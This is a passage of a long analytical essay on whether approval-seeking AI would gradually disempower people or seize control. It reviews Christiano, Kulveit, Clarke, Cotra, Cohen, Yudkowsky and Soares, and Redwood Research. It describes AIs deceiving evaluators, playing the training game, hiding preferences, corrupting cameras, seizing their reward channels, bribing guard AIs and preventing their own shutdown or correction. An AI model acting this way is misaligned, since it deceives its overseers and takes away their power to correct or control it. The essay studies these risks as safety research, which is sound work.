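Christiano didn't present the story as the most likely future. He made the technical problem harder and society more competent than he expected, placing the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognizable in about three years. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have more time to solve the problem. A reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that the story requires people to be unable to recognize the plan as bad even after someone points out the catch, and acknowledged that this was one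 of its more pessimistic assumptions.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A slow loss of control may not require an AI that games its measure. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts a decisive catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. In her main scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights together wear down society's resilience until a chain of events leads to collapse.

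The scenario is a useful warning about the test of proportion, because each harm could be proportionate to the error behind it while the total harm was not. But most of the risks it describes have little to do with approval, so it is weak evidence about approval-optimizing AI.

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence institutions openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but that institutions also serve people because they can't function without them. The government of a city funded by taxes on wages has to care if residents leave or become too ill to work. If AI does the work and automated firms pay the taxes, the government has less reason to care.

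Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in several parts of society at once. In the economy, people would lose their wages and then their role in decisions. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and harmful ideas would spread more easily because a culture would no longer have to keep its members productive to survive. In politics, officials would rely on AI to write and apply the law, until the state was efficient but citizens couldn't influence it. Losses in one area would worsen losses in the others, since people without economic power would find it harder to defend their political power.

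### Who would still be in charge

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper and wrote that he knew of no good solution to the problem. Other readers thought the paper's argument did not fully support its conclusions.

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, first argues that if people stop earning wages but still own the capital, they will receive the income from AI's work. Governments could also tax whatever the AIs earned. Wealth would be concentrated in a few hands, which is bad, but some people would still be in charge. A few dozen people would control the leading states and companies, and if their AI systems were truthful, those systems would warn them that they were about to lose everything. It is hard to see why they would then compete so fiercely that they let it happen. The reply estimates that everyone losing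 power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time for a response. During the years when people were losing influence, they could assign millions of very fast AI systems to alignment research. The problem would shrink if those systems were aligned well enough to improve the next ones, while badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary takeover. Slow displacement therefore requires AI to stay between these two levels of alignment for a long time.

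One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay that even giving every person a fully aligned AI representative might not be enough. If several small states were in an arms race and each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats before the others did. The author was unsure which would happen, and thought the main open question was whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

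A second response applies more directly to approval. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment* proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wise. If a resident would rather not question a cherished belief, an adviser that goes along with this is doing what the resident wants, even if it leads to a disaster the resident would also have wanted to avoid. Developers could build an AI that favors people's more reflective preferences, but they would then be deciding which preferences count, and unwise customers might not buy it.

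*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a similar scenario when it tries to make the strongest opposing case. Around twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer AIs that flatter them and play down future risks. Some people want truthful AI and can buy it, but the others take their warnings as an attack and ignore them. People also adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as not caring what happens in twenty years. This version is more convincing than the original because it explains why people might not use the truthful advice available to them. However, it assumes the AI is at least mildly misaligned, and the reply still presents it as less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

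In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that makes them better. People organize, strike, vote and fight, and many historical trends reversed because they did. This criticism applies less to Christiano, who expected movements for reform and gave reasons why they might fail. OpenAI's quick reversal of its flattering update is a small example of the corrective feedback Jedlička has in mind. But resistance doesn't entirely reassure him, because he thinks the worst disruption might come from social conflict over AI before the most advanced systems exist.

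### How a bad state becomes permanent

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, identified five mechanisms that could keep people from reversing a slow failure.

The first is competition. A city that gave up its adviser would watch its ratings fall while its neighbors' rose, so every city might keep the system even if all would be better off without it. The second is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems weaken the rules meant to restrain them. Clarke points to the $17 million Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019. The third is honest uncertainty. Defenders of the systems can point to rising numbers, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

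Competition, lobbying and uncertainty might only delay a correction, but Clarke's remaining mechanisms, dependence and opposition, could make the delay permanent. If researchers found that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would dispute the finding or redesign the grid, but they would hardly switch it off. AI could become just as hard to give up, especially if society had closed the schools that trained people to do the same work.

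The AI systems might also oppose a correction, because it would lower their scores. Their methods would depend on their goals and deadlines. Clarke imagines an AI police service that has to minimize complaints by the end of each day. It would have no reason to spend a year persuading the public that complaining is pointless, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system with a longer horizon could divide its opponents, cut funding for research into better AI or undermine the leading critics.

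The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed with most of this and thought that dependence and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. He questioned one of Clarke's examples, the use of biased algorithms to predict crime. It wasn't obvious to him that people would, on reflection, prefer going without them if that meant more crime, higher costs and only human bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that using such an algorithm today might make a worse one harder to refuse later.

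### What the precedents show

Clarke looked for cases in which these mechanisms had already operated. Competition, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change, although in that case physics makes the damage permanent. Farming may have made life worse on average for thousands of years, through disease, hard labor and a poorer diet. Farmers nonetheless outnumbered and displaced foragers, and their descendants couldn't easily go back. (Scholars dispute whether farming really did make people worse off.)

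The closest parallel he found is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and tribes without guns were in danger from tribes with them, so each tribe had a good reason to trade. Early contact was mostly peaceful, and trade made many Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

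The Māori case shows that a people can lose much of their power through a series of exchanges that each looked worthwhile, without ever agreeing to the result. It doesn't show that a bad measure can cause such a loss. The British had their own aims and were never trying to earn Māori approval, so they resemble an AI with hidden goals at least as much as one that optimizes a proxy. Unlike an AI's developers, the Māori hadn't built the British and couldn't retrain them.

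CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, provides better evidence about measures. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers also began to misreport crimes and to increase their activity figures by targeting people of the same race and age as known offenders. In New York one year, reported crime was down by 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was only about 40%. Clarke thinks the pressure to improve the figures may have left cities less safe than they would have been without the system.

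If the officers were right, crime fell about half as much as the figures suggested. That is closer to the 135–15 split than to ruin, though the comparison may understate the harm to people whom officers wrongly targeted. CompStat is also weak evidence about lock-in, because outsiders discovered the manipulation, partly by asking the people who had done it. Clarke worried that manipulation by AI would be harder to detect. Shah answered that researchers can examine an AI model more closely than a human mind, so replacing individual officers with AI might not make matters worse. He agreed that a single AI replacing a whole police department could be harder to understand than the department was.

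Clarke chose these cases because the mechanisms had operated in them, so they can't show how often societies escape lock-in. He recommended looking for cases where the same pressures existed but lock-in did not follow.

### How bad the result would be

Even if people did lose control permanently, it isn't clear how they would live. Clarke describes four possibilities. In the worst, people gradually die out, as insects do today when humans take over their habitat. In another, AI has cured disease and aging, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds that give them little satisfaction.

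The other two futures are better than the present. In one, people keep some influence over the future, but only as one force among many, and use perhaps 1% of the resources that humanity could otherwise have had in space. In the other, people correct the proxies well enough along the way to lead worthwhile lives, but still miss much of what they could have achieved. Clarke thought Christiano had the 1% future in mind, but saw no clear reason to consider it the most likely.

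Even a comfortable future would be a catastrophic failure if people could no longer change course. With the budget split 135 and 15, residents are better off than their parents were. But if they can no longer change the budget, they have no protection against the adviser continuing to 149 and 1.

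## The reply that goals about humans keep people alive, informed and able to correct course

The standard example of a goal unrelated to people is making as many paperclips as possible. An AI with that goal would no longer need people once it could run its own factories. But an AI whose goal is for people to be satisfied can't achieve it without them. Defenders of goals about humans therefore expect a badly trained approval-seeker to be much less dangerous than a badly trained paperclip maker.

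### Alive, informed and in charge

The strongest version of this reply has three parts. Residents must be alive to be satisfied, so the city's adviser has a reason to keep them alive. People are angry when they discover a deception, so an adviser that looks ahead has a reason to keep them informed. Most people would also hate to learn that they could no longer dismiss their adviser, so it has a reason to leave them that power.

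None of these claims implies the next. A heavily sedated patient is alive but knows nothing about the treatment, and a prisoner may know exactly what is wrong with the prison and be unable to change it. The claim about survival is also better supported than the other two, because residents have to be alive to be satisfied but only have to believe that they are informed and in charge. A resident who never discovers the deception isn't angry about it, and one who wrongly thinks the city could dismiss its adviser is as content as one who is right.

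### Footage that people would accept

In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Christiano gave a reason to expect people to survive. Suppose an AI predicts the video footage each of its plans would produce and carries out only those plans whose footage people would rate as acceptable. Footage of robots killing someone would fail that test. Christiano thought developers could probably use this method to build systems that really do avoid killing people, as long as specifying the goal was their only problem. He thought the danger came from an AI that had picked up some other goal during training.

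Clarke also read Christiano's slow scenario as one in which AI doesn't directly cause extinction. Clarke thought such systems might leave people alone because they would be pursuing a poor approximation of what people intended, whereas an AI with an arbitrary goal would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

Carl Shulman objected that Christiano himself had described how such a system could go wrong. Changing what a camera shows is much easier than changing the world, so an AI might fake good footage instead of improving what the camera records. It could even help an outside attacker corrupt the camera, and people reviewing its actions might never notice. Christiano answered that most ways of corrupting a camera involve earlier steps that hint at what is coming. A weaker AI could recognize those hints and rate the plan lower. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but late, with a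 robot takeover perhaps a year after things went wrong.

Christiano considered this the easy part of specifying a goal and didn't mean it as reassurance. He complained that people who concentrated on it became optimistic about solutions he thought totally inadequate. In his scenario, the footage still looks fine after people have lost control, and they could see the problem only by understanding facts beyond human comprehension. His comment therefore supports the claim that people would stay alive but contradicts the claim that they would stay informed.

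### Cheaper ways to satisfy people

An AI that wanted people to be satisfied, rather than just footage of satisfied people, might still find that satisfying the people already alive takes more resources than producing satisfied people some other way. Donald Hobson, in a comment on Clarke's essay, considered an AI that wants people to obey the law. It could run education programs, reduce lead pollution, or use nanotechnology to rewire people's brains and make them perfectly law-abiding puppets. Hobson saw no sharp line between these methods. Reducing lead pollution also works by changing people's brains, and almost everyone would welcome it.

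He also imagined a marketing AI that fills every brain with slogans, and a medical AI that wipes out humanity to prevent cancer. People might live under such systems for decades before that happened.

As the cancer example shows, a goal about people may not require any people to exist. An adviser that minimizes complaints gets a perfect score in an empty city. An adviser that maximizes average satisfaction needs only one very happy resident. If 900,000 people rate their lives at 4 and 100,000 rate theirs at 1, the average is 3.7, and it rises to 4 if the less satisfied group disappears. An adviser that maximizes total satisfaction has a reason to keep everyone who adds to the total, but also to replace them with a larger number of people who need less space, food and attention.

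Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this argument from substitutes in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book whose title states their prediction about superintelligent AI built with methods like today's. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they compare people to chickens. Farmers kept chickens because they had no cheaper way to make eggs, but they kept them in miserable conditions and bred them to lay faster. Some modern meat chickens have breasts so large that they can't walk, and several companies are now trying to make beef without cows. An AI that wanted something only people could produce, which could include approval, might likewise clone or breed the best producers, house them with as few resources as possible, and eventually find a way to do without them.

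*But why would the AI kill us?* makes a similar point about horses, which lost most of their economic use but are still around because some people like them. To be safe, people would need an AI that enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy any puppets it could build from the same atoms.

Substitutes for living people need not have bodies. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that scans everyone's brain to save space and leaves the copies alone in a simulation. The first copies to master the simulation then become its permanent dictators. One reader of Christiano's scenarios suggested an arrangement that would use even fewer resources, in which an AI that could reconstruct people from data would archive them and forget about them.

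Yudkowsky and Soares present their examples as illustrations, not predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call such scenarios niche and say that AI would most likely consume the Earth's resources for something else. Their farming argument is about AIs that value things like symmetry or truth, and they grant that an AI that specifically cared about people's welfare would be different. A desire for satisfied people falls somewhere between these cases, because it concerns people, but not necessarily their welfare, and not necessarily the people alive now.

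### What ordinary ratings might rule out

A defender can answer that developers would train an AI on the ratings of ordinary people, not drugged or cloned ones, and that ordinary people would be horrified by a farm of contented clones. An AI that had learned from them what counts as a good result should reject the farm for the same reason it would reject a massacre.

This reply works only if the AI's goal refers to the judgment of people as they are now, rather than the judgment of the people living in the outcome it produces. If an AI rewired a city's residents to approve of the result, they would rate it perfect, but today's people would rate it very low if they saw it clearly. The raters in training haven't been rewired, so the two judgments agree on nearly every example, and the ratings alone can't determine which one the AI learns to pursue.

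Neither J₀ nor J₁ is entirely safe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even as humanity becomes wiser and outgrows them. An AI that pursued J₀ would have a reason to do this, because today's people might disapprove of what their descendants would choose. An AI that pursued J₁ would let values change, but it would also have a reason to change them itself. Christiano's idea of an overseer who thinks for a long time suggests a compromise, in which the AI estimates what today's people would conclude after careful reflection, but it would then need to distinguish reflection from manipulation.

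Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's good behavior in training may be weak evidence of what it would do with far more options. They add that a wish to preserve people would interact with the AI's other desires. People who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive, given the chance, and an AI that was fond of people might similarly alter them. Simply granting wishes could also end badly, because someone might wish for humanity's destruction.

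Some people think this underrates ordinary kindness. Someone who cares about a cow wants that cow to get what it wants, and wouldn't accept a nicer-looking cow-shaped object in its place. An AI with even a little of this attitude wouldn't kill people for a trivial gain. The gain might well be trivial. A commenter in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's growth by about a month. But the same commenter thought killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict with humans.

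Kindness of this sort also differs from wanting approval. A kind adviser would tell residents about the burglaries even if its ratings fell, so evidence that AI might turn out kind is not evidence that approval-seeking is safe. The argument from substitutes shows that an AI can need people without having a reason to keep the present ones as they are, but not that an AI trained on their ratings would want to replace them.

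### Dantzig's diet

People might avoid these futures if they noticed bad goals while the systems were still weak. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), a LessWrong user called grue_slinky argued that people usually apply a new technology too widely, see where it fails and stop using it there, rarely doing much harm along the way.

The main example is George Dantzig, who in 1947 developed the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best combination of quantities within a set of limits. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes his own account of what happened when he used it on himself. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, so Dantzig asked an IBM 701 computer for the diet that would make him feel fullest on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of each food without its water. If xᵢ is the amount of food i, wᵢ its dry weight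 per unit and cᵢ its calories per unit, the computer had to maximize

Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ < 1,500

and to his nutritional requirements. It could choose from more than 500 foods.

The first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as having no water, so the program had counted nearly two tonnes of it as solid food. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and ran the program again. The new menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water, spat it out and set a limit of three. The next menu included two pounds of bran, which his wife, Anne, didn't think he would survive. When he limited the bran, two pounds of molasses took its place. Anne then borrowed some ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

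According to grue_slinky, the early history of computing as a whole went much the same way. People mostly used computers for problems they actually wanted to solve, though someone in 1950 could have worried that people would forget about love, honor and justice because no algorithm could calculate them.

According to the critique, there was also no particular sign of Christiano's slow failure by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. Another objection is that it is unclear why ease of measurement should be the difference that matters. Machine learning was also weak at understanding causes and at learning from small amounts of data. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. A critic could invent a disaster for each of these weaknesses too.

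### Why the vinegar was easy to catch

Dantzig could read each menu before he ate anything. The vinegar was plainly absurd, and one sip was enough to rule out the bouillon. He would also suffer from any mistake himself, and his wife knew about food. The program contained no model of Dantzig, so its search didn't favor menus he would fail to question.

Suppose Dantzig had used a diet adviser trained on his own approval. It would never have suggested 500 gallons of vinegar, because he would have given that menu the lowest possible rating. It would have stopped recommending bouillon after he tried the first cup. The remaining faults would be ones he couldn't taste, such as a vitamin shortage that would make him ill in twenty years. Approval training removes only the errors people notice, much as happened in the experiments with hurried evaluators. The absurd menus warned Dantzig that his measure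 was wrong, and an adviser trained on approval would have given him fewer such warnings.

Readers of the critique also pointed out that Dantzig could ignore his program's advice, whereas developers often have to let a modern learning system act before they can find out what it does. One reader thought that Christiano's scenario would begin only when AI was responsible for more than about 90% of the economy. On that view, neither the history of computing nor the lack of evidence in 2019 reveals much about the scenario.

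There may also have been some evidence already. Clarke quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that social media algorithms learned to make users' views more extreme because people with extreme views click more predictably. If Russell is right, those systems improved their scores by changing the people who produced them, and the users had no equivalent of a mouthful of brine to warn them. (Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, has said that the company changed its system some time ago.)

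Dantzig could also correct the computer by not drinking the vinegar. The city's adviser would be harder to overrule, because an adviser that optimizes for residents' satisfaction may predict that its replacement would satisfy them less. It would then have a reason to preserve their feeling of control while making sure they never dismiss the adviser.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's willingness to let people correct it matters much more than whether people specify its goal well at the start. They also think this willingness would be hard to maintain in a very capable system, because the AI would have to accept changes that greatly altered what it went on to do. Wanting people to be satisfied doesn't give an AI that willingness, but wanting the approval people would give on reflection comes closer, provided that people would on reflection want to keep the power to correct the AI and that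 it gives this wish enough weight.

### Lazy flatterers

One skeptic of AI extinction, a computational physicist, agrees that AI will probably deceive people but doubts that it will conquer them. The physicist argues that most human lies serve laziness rather than ambition. An employee who pretends to be busy, for example, usually isn't seeking power. Developers train AI to impress people but also need to save money on computing power, so they reward systems that look good with little effort.

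If a researcher times mice as they run through a maze but can't see inside it, a mouse that squeezes through a gap in the wall beats one that has learned the route. If the researcher finds and blocks that gap, the mice look for another. The survivors are fast and good at seeming clever, but bad at mazes. Training could produce deceitful, sycophantic and lazy AI by the same process.

Such an AI would be misaligned but not very dangerous. If it spent its effort planning for world domination, a rival that spent the same effort pleasing customers would outcompete it. Taking over the world is also difficult and risky. Developers would always have deleted versions of the AI that annoyed people, so it might well avoid a plan that would annoy everyone. It might hoard money and pay people to protect it, but it could stop there once others found tolerating it easier than fighting it.

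This is a good reason to doubt that every dishonest AI secretly aims to take over the world. It is less convincing for AIs far more capable than people, because it assumes that taking over would still be hard for them. An AI that takes the easiest route to its goal might use force if it were capable enough for force to be easier than the alternatives.

The argument also supports only the claim that people would stay alive. The same skeptic expects people to overestimate these systems, and imagines governments giving them important jobs while conditions get worse even as every measure improves. Christiano's slow failure would look much the same to the people living through it, except that his systems are extremely competent at improving the measures.

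### AIs that want very little

A newer version of the reply relies on the possibility that an AI wants very little, whether or not its goal concerns people. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares some unintended AI motives to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but hunger is compatible with being a good person, and food is fairly cheap. If an AI wants a grader to give it a high score, the developers can provide one at almost no cost, without changing the model they deploy. Redwood suggests that they do so as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously.

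The developers first have to learn what the AI wants and how much of it is enough. In the proposed experiment, they give it a real task and a choice between two payments. It can have a guaranteed payment S, or it can have a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome, such as an average score. The developers adjust S until the AI is indifferent between the two. If u measures how much it wants each outcome, then

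u(S) = 0.99 × u(best) + 0.01 × u(neutral).

If the best outcome is worth 1 to the AI and the neutral outcome 0, S is worth 0.99. The developers then give the AI S on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. An AI whose unintended wants were all easy to satisfy would have almost nothing left to gain by rebelling, so it would try only if it were nearly certain to succeed or doubted that the developers would keep providing S.

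Satiation could also make an AI more honest. Redwood compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who controls the food but may look for scraps when the trainer can't see it. AI does more and more work that people can't check closely, and an AI whose score doesn't depend on the result has less reason to make the result look better than it is. An adviser that was sure of its five could report a rise in burglaries without losing anything. If it also had some real desire to help the city, that desire would influence its actions more.

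The AI might instead do less work. If its reward were already guaranteed, it might give up on code that it would otherwise keep trying to fix after a tenth failure. Redwood thinks developers could test for this and perhaps train it away, though the training might make the AI harder to satisfy.

A more serious problem arises if 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power. Once the 90% is satisfied, the AI acts mainly on its desire for power. It would still be cautious, because the developers could stop giving it what it wants if they caught it seeking power. But satisfying the AI could also hide the problem from them, as they might dismiss a dangerous habit as a harmless quirk and would see fewer natural examples of misbehavior to learn from.

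Redwood's attempt to ask a model about its preferences shows how early this work is. In two conversations, Redwood gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a history question and offered it either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model reluctantly chose the donation once and rejected both options the other time, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. A summary of its reasoning in one conversation included a denial that it secretly wanted "a number to go up". Redwood took this as a sign that the model thought such a wish would be unwelcome. A model that did have such a wish would then have a reason to hide it.

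Redwood Research recommends satiation mainly for the limited period when AI systems can help with safety research but can't yet overpower their developers. It doesn't expect satiation to control an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

Satiation suits some approval-seekers much better than others. A developer can easily give an AI a high score for one episode, but can't simply provide satisfaction across a whole city over many years, because that depends on events outside the developer's control. An adviser that seeks as much of that satisfaction as possible will never have enough. In this respect, an AI with a goal about people is harder to satisfy than one whose goal concerns only a number in a database, though the second AI also becomes hard to satisfy if it seeks certainty that nobody will ever change the number.

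## The case that an approval-seeker would take over to secure approval

An AI that wants good ratings depends on people who can withhold them. If residents learn that the city's adviser hid a wave of burglaries, they can give it low ratings. The city can also retrain the adviser or switch it off, which would end its ratings. If the adviser cares about its future ratings, these powers threaten what it wants, and the threat would disappear if residents and the city lost those powers.

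Researchers described this incentive before chatbots trained on human ratings existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that when a person helps to supply the reward, the agent has a reason to coerce or harm that person. It compares the agent and its reward function to opponents, where the agent can try anything that might raise its reward but the reward function never adapts. One suggested remedy is to make the reward function an agent too, and have it look for situations that the system rates highly and people rate poorly. But this second agent would have to be more powerful than the first, so developers would need a reason to trust it.

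### Alex in the laboratory

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra described how ordinary training could lead from this incentive to a takeover. In her story, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research.

Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that Magma keeps building more powerful models, even past the point where they could defeat humanity. The second is that training on human feedback across many kinds of task is enough to produce such a model. The third is that Magma works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday use but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra concludes that if all three hold, a takeover is more likely than not. She doesn't claim that Magma's haste or carelessness is realistic, because her aim is to work out what would happen without better precautions.

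Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from programming and games to business advice. Human evaluators decide much of the reward, though they sometimes defer to an automatic measure such as a game score. By the end, Alex can make creative plans, and it knows that it is a model in training, who rates it, and what those people tend to get wrong. Alex doesn't need a brilliant insight to learn this, because Magma teaches it how such training works so that it can do machine-learning research.

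At this point, honesty no longer earns the best score. Cotra writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by keeping quiet about the Earth going around the sun. Magma's evaluators presumably have mistaken beliefs too, so training favors a model that works out what they will reward and does that. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". More thoughtful evaluators or harder tests would change what earns a high score, but honesty could tie with the training game only if Magma removed every case in which Alex could tell that deception would raise its score.

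The harm is limited in the laboratory. Consultants and politicians often slightly distort the truth to please the people who judge them, and few would call that an existential threat.

### Alex in the world

Magma then connects a huge number of copies of Alex to the internet and keeps training them on the results of their work. The copies speed up research, including work on computer chips and AI, which makes them more numerous and more capable. Change soon becomes so fast and unfamiliar that Magma's researchers can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex when profits rise or when people seem better off.

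Cotra argues that seizing control eventually becomes the best way to earn reward because people can't always give Alex the maximum. Training works by scoring better results more highly, so if everything got full marks, nothing would push Alex to improve. People also make mistakes when scoring. If Alex controlled its own rewards, it could have the maximum forever. As the copies of Alex grow more powerful, an attempt to seize control becomes more likely to succeed, until it offers more expected reward than continued good behavior.

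She thinks this is true of most things that "reward" could mean. If Alex's goal is a high number in a database, it could seize the database and defend it. If its goal is for certain people to enter a high number, it could force them to. If its goal is for people to believe that it does good work, it could control everything they see or alter their beliefs directly. In the last two cases the goal concerns people, so Alex has a reason to keep at least some of them alive, as defenders of such goals expect, but it would be coercing or deceiving them.

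A more capable model wouldn't be safer in this respect. Many familiar safety problems arise because a model fails to apply what it learned to new conditions, and these problems tend to shrink as models improve. Alex, however, learned to get high rewards and successfully continues to do so when new ways of getting them become available.

Alex might want something other than reward. Cotra expects a takeover in that case too, since almost any motive would be easier to pursue free of human control. The main exception she allows is an Alex that wants to empower people, but she doubts that training would favor that motive over others, because acting on it openly would have reduced Alex's reward. Her argument about other motives makes her prediction of a takeover more robust, but an Alex with one of those motives is a schemer, so the argument isn't evidence about what an approval-seeker would do.

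If Magma caught a failed takeover attempt, the obvious response would be to give it a very low reward. That would teach Alex to avoid anything people could later punish, but it would not discourage an attempt that succeeded before anyone could respond. The penalty would therefore encourage Alex to wait until an attempt was more likely to succeed.

Cotra called the story very simplified and said she wasn't confident even of its conditional conclusion. The story's claim about full marks applies only to a model that is still learning from its rewards. Developers could still satiate a model after they finished training it, but Magma never stops training Alex. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning from people's ratings while they work.

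### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider an idealized agent that must learn its goal from experience. Cohen explained the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

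Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and is never wrong. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent tries to learn what determines the reward, and two explanations fit everything it has seen:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

An agent that accepts the first explanation will try to improve the world, while one that accepts the second will try to control what the camera sees. The explanations predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with another number on it. If the agent put the paper there, its reward would match the number on the paper, and it would reject the first explanation. Cohen and colleagues describe the general problem as distinguishing a message from what the message is about. When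 people send a high reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and nothing it observes can prove otherwise.

This problem would remain even if the city's residents knew everything about crime. Their ratings would still have to reach the adviser through some physical channel, and the adviser could come to care about the signal at the end of that channel.

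Cohen argues that an agent planning to cover the camera would have a reason to take over, because people who could still switch it off would do so when they noticed. The agent would also keep adding defenses, since going from 99.9999% to 99.99999% sure of its reward would still raise the expected total. It would go on using energy to protect the camera, including energy that people need to grow food. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

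### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen readily discussed how each might fail.

| Assumption | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The agent can guess where its reward comes from at least as well as a person could. | Trained habits may be enough for a narrow task. |
| It plans rationally and knows when information is worth seeking. | Developers could build an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions. |
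| It doesn't start out nearly certain that the reward is the number on the box. | One explanation may be much simpler than the other, as it is for a chess program. |
| It can test the explanations cheaply. | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards can't spare the time. |
| Some of the actions open to it would lead to a takeover. | Developers could confine it. |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. | Other AI systems might defend people. |

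How likely an AI is to form a theory about the physical source of its reward depends on its setting. For a chess program, "I get a reward when I win" is a far simpler theory than one about a planet, a computer and a circuit that records wins. The program would have no reason to seriously consider the second theory, and could hardly test it through chess moves. An adviser that has to understand cameras, databases and city offices for its work already has most of the knowledge it needs to form the more complicated theory.

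Developers could try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". The agent might then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. That explanation is more complicated than the original, and with enough such complications the agent might stop considering it. Cohen said he would like to see researchers study this.

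Some researchers reject the premise that a trained agent would think about reward. They argue that training uses reward to shape a model's behavior, much as a breeder selects dogs that do a trick well, and that the model doesn't have to know about the reward any more than the dogs have to know about the breeder. Cohen replied that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out during each game what counts as success. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with whatever it observes. The reply is convincing for AIs that have to learn new goals as they work, but less so for a model that finished learning before anyone used it.

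Cohen himself has designed an agent that violates the assumption about planning. It considers many theories that fit its experience and judges each action by the worst outcome any of them predicts. At least one theory will predict disaster for a drastic new action, so the agent keeps to familiar actions. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead. Cohen expects it to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

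Another of Cohen's designs puts the agent in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks questions and rates the answers. The agent optimizes only for the ratings it gets before the operator leaves. It has no incentive to influence anything that happens afterward, though it might flatter the operator or give plausible but false answers. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this would be bad but not a disaster, since developers could keep adjusting the agent until its answers were useful.

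He was more doubtful that other AI systems would protect people. If the guards also want reward, a more powerful agent can offer to guarantee it, and they have no reason to refuse. Redwood Research similarly worries that an AI its developers can easily satisfy is also easy for anyone else to bribe. But a bribe has to be believable, and a guard that is rewarded today for reporting misconduct has no obvious reason to protect another AI unless it expects that AI to win and return the favor.

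A commenter on *What failure looks like* gave another reason to doubt that AIs would easily combine against people: the most influential systems also have the most to lose from an upheaval. The commenter compared them to world leaders, who could cause chaos by all launching coups on the same day but are unlikely to do so unless they can make binding promises to one another. Another reader replied that such failures can happen with little coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period.

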